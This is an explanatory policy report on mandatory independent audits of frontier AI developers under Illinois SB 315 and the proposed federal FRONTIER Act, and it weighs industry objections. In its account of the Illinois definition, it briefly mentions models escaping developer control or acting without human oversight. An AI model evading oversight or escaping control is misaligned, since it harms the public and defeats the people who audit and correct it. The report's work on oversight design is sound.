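# Objections to mandatory audits of frontier AI models, and whether they hold up

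## What a frontier AI audit is and what the laws require

A frontier AI audit is an examination, by outsiders, of how a company that builds the most powerful general-purpose AI models handles the dangers those models could create. Until 2026 no American law required one. In July of that year, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Later that month, six members of Congress introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require a similar yearly audit and, for the very biggest companies, continuing review by a government-licensed private body.

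Trade associations that lobby for AI companies object to such mandates. They argue that no standards exist to audit against, too few people can do the work, audits would expose secrets and cost too much, and voluntary review already does the job. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of audit. People use the word for at least three different exercises, and a decisive objection to one can be irrelevant to another.

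### The parts of an audit

The most familiar kind of audit is financial. A company's managers prepare accounts and claim they give a fair picture of the year. Investors cannot go through the invoices themselves, so an accountant with no stake in the company does it for them. The accountant compares ledger entries with bank statements, counts some of the inventory, writes to a few customers to confirm what they owe, and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Accounting rules define "fair" in detail, including the month in which a sale counts as revenue.

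In an audit of an AI company, the company makes a claim, for instance that it follows its own safety procedures. An independent examiner gathers evidence and compares it with audit criteria, the benchmarks for judging whether the claim holds. Without criteria, the examiner could report little more than impressions. The examiner then gives a conclusion to readers who could not have checked the claim themselves.

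Audit criteria are easy to confuse with auditing standards, which govern the auditor's work, such as how much evidence is enough, which business ties disqualify an auditor, and what the auditor must document. Financial auditors have long had both. Someone who complains that AI audits lack "standards" may mean either, and fixing one gap does not fix the other.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they can give. Auditors check only a sample, and a determined company can hide things from them during a short visit. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale called the AI Assurance Levels, which runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit covers particular systems for a limited time. The middle levels require more access and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 would require continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. Two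 reports could therefore reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Three reviews of one promise

Suppose a developer publicly promises to test every model for bioweapons assistance before release. An outsider could examine that promise in three ways.

A **model evaluation** is a test of the model. Biologists and engineers give it tasks that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with, and they compare its answers with what the same person could get from a textbook or a search engine. They may run the tests both with and without the model's safeguards. The finding applies to one model on one date under stated conditions, and doesn't show whether the company tested its other models.

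In a **compliance audit**, the auditor checks the company's records. She lists everything the company released during the year, preferably using public announcements and customer access logs, because a model that skipped testing may also be missing from the safety team's list. For each release, she compares the test date with the date customers got access. Suppose there were seven releases, and six were tested before launch. The test report for the seventh, a cheaper version of an existing model, is dated four days after launch. The staff explain that they thought the parent model's test covered it. The auditor now has to decide what "every model" means, and if the company never defined the phrase, she may be unable to say whether it broke its promise. She needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a real test report, but she does not need to rerun the biology tests.

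In an **adequacy assessment**, the assessor judges whether the risk would be low enough if the company kept its promise to the letter. The invented promise does badly because it commits the company only to testing. Staff could learn from the test that the model gives expert help with a weapon, release it anyway and still have kept the promise. The test might consist of forty multiple-choice questions. It might cover only the version that refuses dangerous requests, though someone who stole the model could remove the refusals. The promise also concerns only release, so it doesn't cover what employees do with the model inside the company beforehand. To reach a judgment, the assessor has to decide how much risk is too much, which can't be determined from test scores or records.

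The three reviews can reach different verdicts. If the seventh model turns out to be harmless, it passes the model evaluation while the company fails the compliance audit. If the company had put its forty questions to all seven models on time, it would have passed the compliance audit with a testing programme that nobody should rely on. The reviews still share evidence. A compliance auditor can use a test report to confirm that the test took place, and an adequacy assessor can use it to judge how well the safeguards worked.

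### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Law-firm summaries disagree about when SB 315 became law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives 7 July. The enacted text carries no signing date, but 6 July is almost certainly right, because Capitol News Illinois (2026) published a photograph from the signing event with that date, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline gives the same date. The discrepancy has no practical effect, since every duty runs from a calendar date in the statute or from the day a company grows large enough.

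The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The safety framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, but a company that crosses the size threshold later has 90 days from the day it qualifies to meet the audit duty. Developers must retain an auditor "annually", but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report may not appear until well into 2028, or later if the work is slow.

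The duty applies to few companies. A developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which the Act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory controlled by a large conglomerate can qualify through the conglomerate's revenue. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require audits, but they use the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins. A company covered by those laws will therefore very probably be covered in Illinois too, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

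The subject, catastrophic risk, is also narrow. The Illinois General Assembly defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, and it leaves biased hiring software and privacy breaches to other laws.

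An auditor will spend the most time on the safety framework, a document that must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of third parties to assess risk, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), its response to incidents, and the risks from using models inside the company. The statute sets no minimum for any of these. A developer must have thresholds, for example, but it decides how high to set them. Once it has published the framework, however, it must comply with it. Much of what the auditor checks will therefore be commitments that the company wrote for itself, and precise commitments give the auditor more to find fault with than vague ones.

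The audit covers compliance with only the tenth section of the Act, although Latham & Watkins describes it as covering compliance with the Act. That section contains the framework duties, the reports that developers must publish with each new model, the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider whether the company's public safety claims were true, which is a larger job than checking procedures. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in a different section.

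The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, as companies pay their financial auditors, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result. The Act creates no licence for auditors and no state body to inspect their work. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer other services could audit it. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which assumes that such standards exist for frontier AI audits.

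Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols, such as making auditors read documents on its premises, forbidding them to take notes or copies, and binding them to confidentiality. The Act does not require the developer to keep these restrictions as light as possible. The only limit is that auditors must still get the access they reasonably need, so a ban on notes that stopped them from writing the report would presumably breach the Act.

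The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a looser test than full compliance. It must explain any material deviations, include any recommendations the auditor has for them, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The auditor must also disclose the methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the names of the staff and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The Act prescribes no assurance level, so these disclosures help readers judge how deep the audit went.

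Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law, but it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. The audit clause gives officials no clear way to obtain the full text, even if they suspect a company of mislabeling an embarrassing finding as a trade secret. The company must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so it would still exist if a court wanted it.

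After notice and a hearing, the emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. Only the attorney general can seek penalties over the audit and the framework, and must bring a civil suit to do so. These penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Skipping the audit is a violation, and so is failing to comply with one's own framework. A bad audit result is not in itself a violation, but an unfavourable report would show the attorney general where to look for such failures. The penalties apply to developers, and the Act provides none for an auditor who does careless work.

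### The federal bill: two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, borrows much from Illinois but goes further. Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a stand-alone measure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill divides developers into tiers by size, and each tier carries every duty of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A very large developer would therefore need both a compliance auditor and an independent verification organization (IVO), the bill's term for a private body that the government licenses to assess developers.

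| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Kind of review | Compliance audit | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
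| Reviewer | Independent third party | Independent third party | Licensed IVO |
| Start (whichever is later) | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence, or 90 days after qualifying |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

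The Illinois and federal size tests would cover different companies. Illinois would not require an audit of a laboratory that has $60 million in yearly revenue and has spent $2 billion on training models over three years, but the federal bill would require one every year. Young companies that raise a lot of money before they sell much fit this description, and their models can be as capable as any other company's.

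The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives bill follows the Illinois clause almost word for word on independence, fees, security protocols and the contents of the report, with small differences elsewhere. The federal auditor would check compliance only with the developer's framework, not with the surrounding transparency duties. Access would extend beyond materials to records, personnel and systems, and would have to be timely. A developer that redacted a publication would have to send the unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would also issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which would give auditors some criteria that the companies had not written.

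In the upper tier, an IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines with a formula. The review would include models that the company uses only internally. It would be continuous, and the IVO would choose how often to report, with at most six months between reports.

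To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date as the technology changes. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The U.S. House of Representatives bill therefore leaves private bodies to propose assessment methods, and a government office to accept or refuse them, instead of prescribing a method itself. An IVO could subcontract parts of the work to specialists but would remain responsible for all of it.

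Suppose an IVO delivers a report listing weaknesses on 1 March. The company and the Under Secretary receive it at the same time, so the company can't negotiate a softer version once the report is final. By 15 March the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and that opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO learns in May that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, perhaps because the model has shown a new ability, it must issue a supplementary report within seven days.

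An IVO could not itself stop a release. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. The bill penalises a developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer its reports or publish them, but sets no separate penalty for refusing to carry out a recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations are to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, but they have not yet been written, so it is unclear how much force an ordinary adverse finding would have.

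The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives IVOs a reason to be strict, because an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. But the bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The licence would therefore be the main check on a careless IVO, and much would depend on the office that grants it. The rules on security restrictions are stricter than in the lower tier. A company's restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its access in its report.

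### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they want uniform national rules instead of differing state ones. The bill would bar states from imposing their own audit duties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a copy from 9 September, records that the House received the bill on 23 July and referred it the same day to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, with no later action. Whether either committee took up the bill in the autumn is unconfirmed, though the enactment of a law this large would have been hard to miss.

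The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lawmakers could still attach its text to a larger bill in the last weeks of the session, but a bill that has not left committee is a poor candidate for that. Otherwise, somebody must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats are due to control both chambers, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). The proposal may well return, since Democrats were among its original sponsors, but its thresholds and its treatment of state law could change. For companies planning ahead, the audit duty that already exists is the one in the Illinois Act.

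### California and the European Union

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, from state senator Jerry McNerney, resembles the federal IVO scheme. As first drafted, it would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against certain lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 text of AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a public register of AI auditors, imposed rules of conduct on them and given the public a way to report misconduct. It would not have required any developer to have an audit. Illinois requires a company to hire a competent auditor but created nothing similar to AB 1405's system, so it has no official list of who qualifies.

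The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, provides for independent outsiders to evaluate models in addition to the company's own evaluations. These outside evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and adequate security. In the terms used above, this is a review of the model, and the evaluator need not check whether the company followed its procedures all year.

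The Code excuses a signatory from the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable.

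The American texts handle a shortage of reviewers differently. Under the federal bill, the duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the government had licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would be postponed indefinitely if none were available. Neither the federal compliance audit nor the Illinois audit has this condition. The Illinois Act does not exempt a large developer that cannot find a qualified auditor in 2028, so the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue.

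## Who objects, who does not, and what each objection must show

Opponents of the Illinois bill, most of them trade associations, stressed that a company might be unable to find a qualified auditor in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to find one, supported the bill.

### The split over Illinois

NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. TechNet, a fourth association, made a similar objection. Its representative told a Senate committee on 20 May that Illinois would be asking private firms for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according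 to Capitol News Illinois's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, told an Illinois House committee that the audit clause created an "impossible compliance obligation", in written testimony titled *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). She asked legislators to reject the bill, or at least to delete the clause. Failing that, she asked them to commission a study of whether the auditors and standards exist or realistically could, and to let any duty begin only afterwards. She added in a footnote that NetChoice's views do not necessarily represent those of its members, so her testimony is poor evidence of what any particular AI company thinks, even one that belongs to NetChoice.

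The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected to the expense. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that startups with few or no lawyers would spend scarce capital on compliance. The audit duty starts at $500 million in revenue, but according to Capitol News Illinois, Kudon said that this figure will come to look small as the industry grows, and that small companies adapting someone else's large model may fall under the definition of a frontier developer. He may prove right about the figure in time, but a startup that falls under the definition has no audit duty unless it also meets the revenue threshold.

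OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI said it supported the bill because it wanted a national standard aimed at the most capable models and the worst harms. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI also published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois together. Anthropic was among the parties whose requests shaped the bill's amendments.

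The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI on the audit clauses in Illinois and in Congress are unconfirmed, and trade-association testimony should not be treated as evidence of them. Google and Meta did take positions on an earlier California bill, SB 1047. A 2024 legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. ThePrint reported that both companies wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, and that Meta told him the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development.

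Meta's letter comes closest to today's argument about audits. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter, in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman was writing about safety testing, for which he said nobody had agreed on benchmarks. His complaint was about model evaluations, so we can't infer from it whether Meta would object to an auditor checking that the company had run the tests it promised to run.

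### SB 1047: a clause that few companies attacked

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor to assess their compliance with the bill. A new state board would have set auditing standards, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The companies wrote little about these audit provisions in their letters on SB 1047.

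In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill without amendments. It worried mainly that the state would prescribe safety measures and penalise companies for departing from them before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans, tell the truth about them, and face liability if a deficient plan contributed to a catastrophe. It did not mention the audit clause.

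Anthropic raised audits only in August, in its second letter on the bill, after legislators had adopted many of its amendments. In that letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he objected to how the audit provisions were drafted. He worried that a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge compliance with everything in the bill, including a duty to take "reasonable care". He thought this could produce clear standards and a working audit profession if done well, but could draw audits away from the bill's core safety provisions if done badly. He also named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable while the science is changing.

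Amodei's worry about a state body with power over auditors is also in tension with the case the trade associations later made in Illinois, where Bos complained that the state had set up no process for producing auditing standards. A legislature may therefore draw an objection whether it gives that job to an agency or leaves it to the market.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. It argued that the federal government should handle the national security and competitiveness questions that frontier models raise, and it too did not mention audits. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is nearly fair, because although OpenAI named the bill's safety protocols and the state agencies that would enforce them, it was objecting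 to a state being in charge.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered models based on cost and scale, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models were just as dangerous. That objection would apply to almost any duty in the bill, whether or not it involved an auditor.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: clauses that disappeared

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose final report in June 2025 recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The following month, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, gained a clause that called for yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The later Illinois design is similar. The SB 53 audits would have started only in 2030, to give what the Assembly committee's July analysis called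 a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

By September the clause was gone. The committee's analysis that month listed its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not record which opponents had asked for which change.

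The concessions did not win the associations over, at least at first. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet would support it only with further amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Still, an audit duty more than four years away had been dropped from the bill, which is weak evidence that a later start date alone would not satisfy opponents of audits.

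In their joint letter on SB 53, these last three groups also complained that the bill covered too few companies. They argued that small firms can build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In Illinois, however, Kudon complained that the law might reach too many small firms, so legislators who lower the threshold to please one part of the industry will annoy another.

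Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53, which did not require audits. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates. It also acknowledged a commercial concern, writing that without such a law, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that already pays for safety work has an interest in rules that make its rivals pay too.

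New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause, but it is less clear when or why. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report every year to the attorney general, according to MultiState. Under the enacted version, large developers only have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The NYU Stern Center says that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) does not list audits among the provisions removed by the governor's December rewrite. Legislators may have dropped the clause earlier.

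The evidence of lobbying over the rewrite as a whole is better. The San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists used a New York procedure that lets the governor negotiate amendments privately before signing a bill. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, blamed pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News. But unnamed sources told Transformer that the governor's changes went beyond what the state's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had been seeking (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). Lobbying may well have led to the audit clause's removal, but nobody has documented that link.

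Critics have also accused supporters of self-interest. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator described SB 1047 as an attempt by the market leaders to shut out smaller rivals. Transformer replied that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Two market leaders did endorse the Illinois bill, but requiring only large companies to buy an audit would be an odd way to shut out startups. The requirement could hurt a company just over the revenue threshold, because the same fee would take a larger share of its income.

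### How Illinois kept its clause

The Illinois audit clause survived because legislators amended it quickly. In committee on 13 May 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Within about a week, amendments clarified who could do an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Capitol News Illinois reported that the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all made recommendations or requests, and that the amendments eased some Republicans' concerns. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously.

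The trade associations kept objecting after the amendments. TechNet repeated its concern about missing standards that same week. Bos cited the 2028 date in testimony she wrote on 26 May, so she was objecting to the amended version.

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed a federal mandate for outside assessment for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, though OpenAI supports only parts of the bill. Since its 2024 letter, OpenAI has changed its position on state regulation more than on audits. It used to argue that states should leave frontier models to Washington, but it has since endorsed the strictest state law in the country.

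### Three strengths of objection

An objection to audits may apply to all audits, to requiring them now, or to a single clause in a particular law. Each of these objections needs different evidence, and lobbyists have little reason to specify which one their evidence supports.

Anyone who objects to all audits has to show a flaw that could not be fixed by delaying the audits, drafting the rules better or changing the method. An example of a badly designed audit is not enough, because a better design might fix the problem.

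Someone who objects to imposing a mandate now has to show that something audits need is missing and will still be missing when the duty begins, which in Illinois is a little under fifteen months away. The objector also has to show that the law will not itself create what is missing, which is harder. The NYU Stern Center expects the Illinois law to do so, because firms will train auditors and write methods once they know that customers must buy audits. If so, a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2028. But this is still a prediction, and a deadline can attract bad auditors as easily as good ones.

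Someone who objects to one clause needs to show only that the clause does harm and that different wording would not. Curran did this, and the bill changed. Supporters of audits also object to individual clauses. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model behind the federal bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

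The quickest way to classify an objection is to ask what remedy the objector would accept. Bos's language suggests the audits are impossible, but she would accept a feasibility study followed by a later start, so her argument, if it succeeds, counts against imposing a mandate now. The table applies the same test to the main objections, each in the strongest form its supporters could reasonably defend.

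| Objection | Strongest form | What it counts against | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standards | Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could not know in advance what would pass. | A mandate now | Separate auditors check the same company against its own framework and reach the same conclusions. |
| Unreliable tests | Model evaluations miss dangerous abilities, so nobody can say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. | The federal bill's adequacy clause; a compliance audit needs only proof that the tests took place | Evaluations before release predict what models later do in use, or assessors can reach sound judgments from other evidence. |
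| Too few auditors | Most people with the right skills work for the developers, so a deadline would force companies to hire reviewers who are unqualified or not independent. | A mandate now | Enough independent firms have qualified staff free by the deadline to serve every covered company. |
| Empty formality | The company picks the auditor, pays the fee and writes the promises, so a clean report reassures the public and changes nothing. | Any audit, if no change to selection, payment or criteria would help; otherwise the clauses that set them | Audits with similar arrangements in other industries have exposed serious failures and led companies to fix them. |
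| Trade secrets and security | Every outsider with access is another route for a leak of model weights or weapons-related findings, and nobody can reverse such a leak. | Any audit, if no safe form of access exists; otherwise the access clause | Auditors reach well-supported conclusions under tight controls, without taking sensitive material away. |
| Cost and delay | Audits take money and senior staff away from safety work that would reduce risk more. | Any audit, if this holds even for the largest companies; otherwise the size threshold | Completed audits use a small share of a safety team's time and find problems that the team had missed. |
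| Overlapping state rules | Several states demand different audits of the same conduct, which multiplies the work without adding safety. | State audit clauses, but not a single federal duty | One report satisfies every state that requires an audit. |
| Voluntary review is enough | Leading developers already invite outside reviewers and can improve the reviews faster than a legislature can amend a statute. | A mandate now | Developers skip, restrict or withhold outside reviews when the results would be inconvenient. |

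Some of these objections undermine others. Anyone who argues that voluntary review is enough accepts that outsiders can examine a frontier developer and learn something useful, so they cannot also claim that nobody is able to do it. They can still argue that there are too few capable reviewers for every covered company, but that objection weakens with each new firm that can do the work.

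## No standards to audit against

NetChoice's Amy Bos told Illinois legislators that their bill on auditing frontier AI set out no method for the audits, no standards for what they should assess and no way for anyone to develop them. In her testimony, she called this problem "more fundamental" than a market that needs time. She argued that an audit needs criteria and a method, that nobody has written either for the safety of frontier models, and that a law demanding such an audit could therefore penalize a company for failing to do the impossible.

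TechNet makes a milder objection that is easier to defend. Its representative Ninia Linero complained about "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol News Illinois. If she is right, the audits are possible, but the result may depend on which audit firm the company hires.

Accountants would accept Bos's first premise, because their own rules contain it. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. Before taking on a job, the practitioner must establish that there are "suitable criteria" for judging the subject. Suitable criteria are relevant to the people who will use the report, leave out nothing important, favour no side and make sense to a reader. They are also reliable, meaning that different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent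 results. Linero's complaint about subjectivity is, in effect, that the Illinois criteria would not be reliable in this sense.

The second premise is harder to judge, because Bos uses the word "standards" for several different things.

### Four meanings of one word

An audit of a frontier AI model needs four kinds of standards, and any of them can exist without the others. A restaurant inspection needs the same four. The first covers what the restaurant should do, such as keeping its fridges below five degrees and logging the temperature twice a day. The second sets how many bacteria on a chopping board are too many, and the third covers how to count them. The fourth covers the inspector's own work, such as how many fridges to open and whether she may inspect a relative's restaurant.

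| Meaning of "standards" | Question it answers | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit criteria | What should the company have done? | For a compliance audit, the Illinois Act and the company's own safety framework. For an adequacy assessment, a formula in the federal bill, plus regulations that nobody has written yet. |
| Risk thresholds | How much danger is too much? | Developers set their own. Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill gives an acceptable probability of catastrophe. |
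| Test methods | How does one measure what a model can do? | Many exist, but neither text prescribes any. |
| Auditing standards | How should the auditor work? | General ones exist, including ISAE 3000. Rules specific to frontier AI are at the stage of proposals. |

Bos's claim about the last row is well supported if she means rules written for frontier AI. The Illinois bill's wording made her point easier to argue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, required auditors only to follow "best practices". The Senate passed the bill on 21 May after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). By then the clause also required "generally accepted auditing standards" and demonstrated competence. Five days after the vote, Bos objected that the bill relied on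 standards that did not exist.

American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover AI safety. A court could read the phrase that narrowly and find that no standards fit. It could also read the phrase to mean recognised professional rules for independent examinations in general, in which case ISAE 3000 is an obvious candidate. The broader reading seems more likely, since judges tend to avoid interpretations that leave a clause with no effect. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids the problem by requiring compliance auditors to follow generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", a list that omits the word "standards".

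ISAE 3000, a general auditing standard, requires an auditor to find suitable criteria before she starts, but it doesn't supply them. Whether she can find any depends on which review she is doing.

### Auditing two clauses

The Illinois audit covers one section of the Act and the safety framework that section requires, so Bos was wrong that nothing in the bill indicates what the audit should assess. But some of the duties in that section work much better as audit criteria than others. The following example uses two clauses from the enacted text and an invented company to show the difference.

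One clause requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version on its website within 30 days, with a justification. Suppose a company's safety committee votes on 3 March to raise the threshold at which the company treats a model as dangerous, and the revised framework appears online on 20 April. The auditor compares the versions in the company's document system, reads the committee's minutes and checks the publication date against a web archive that the company doesn't control. She finds that the company took 48 days to publish, so it was 18 days late.

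Staff might reply that nobody applied the new threshold until 25 March, so the company made the modification that day and published it 26 days later, within the limit. The Act doesn't specify whether a company "makes" a change when it approves it or when it starts using it. It also doesn't define "material", though it would be hard to call a higher danger threshold immaterial. The auditor can report both dates and explain which reading she adopted and why. Another auditor would find the same dates in the same documents, and a reader who prefers the other reading can work out whether the publication was late under it. The auditor must then decide whether one late publication prevents her from concluding that the company "substantially complied". It probably doesn't, but she should still report the delay if she considers it material.

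The second clause is much harder to audit. A framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Suppose the company's framework repeats those words and promises a review before any extensive internal use. Access logs show that 40 engineers were using a new model on 1 June, 300 on 20 June and 900 on 1 July. The safety team signed its review on 20 June. The company broke its promise if "extensively" means more than 100 people, but kept it if the word means more than 500.

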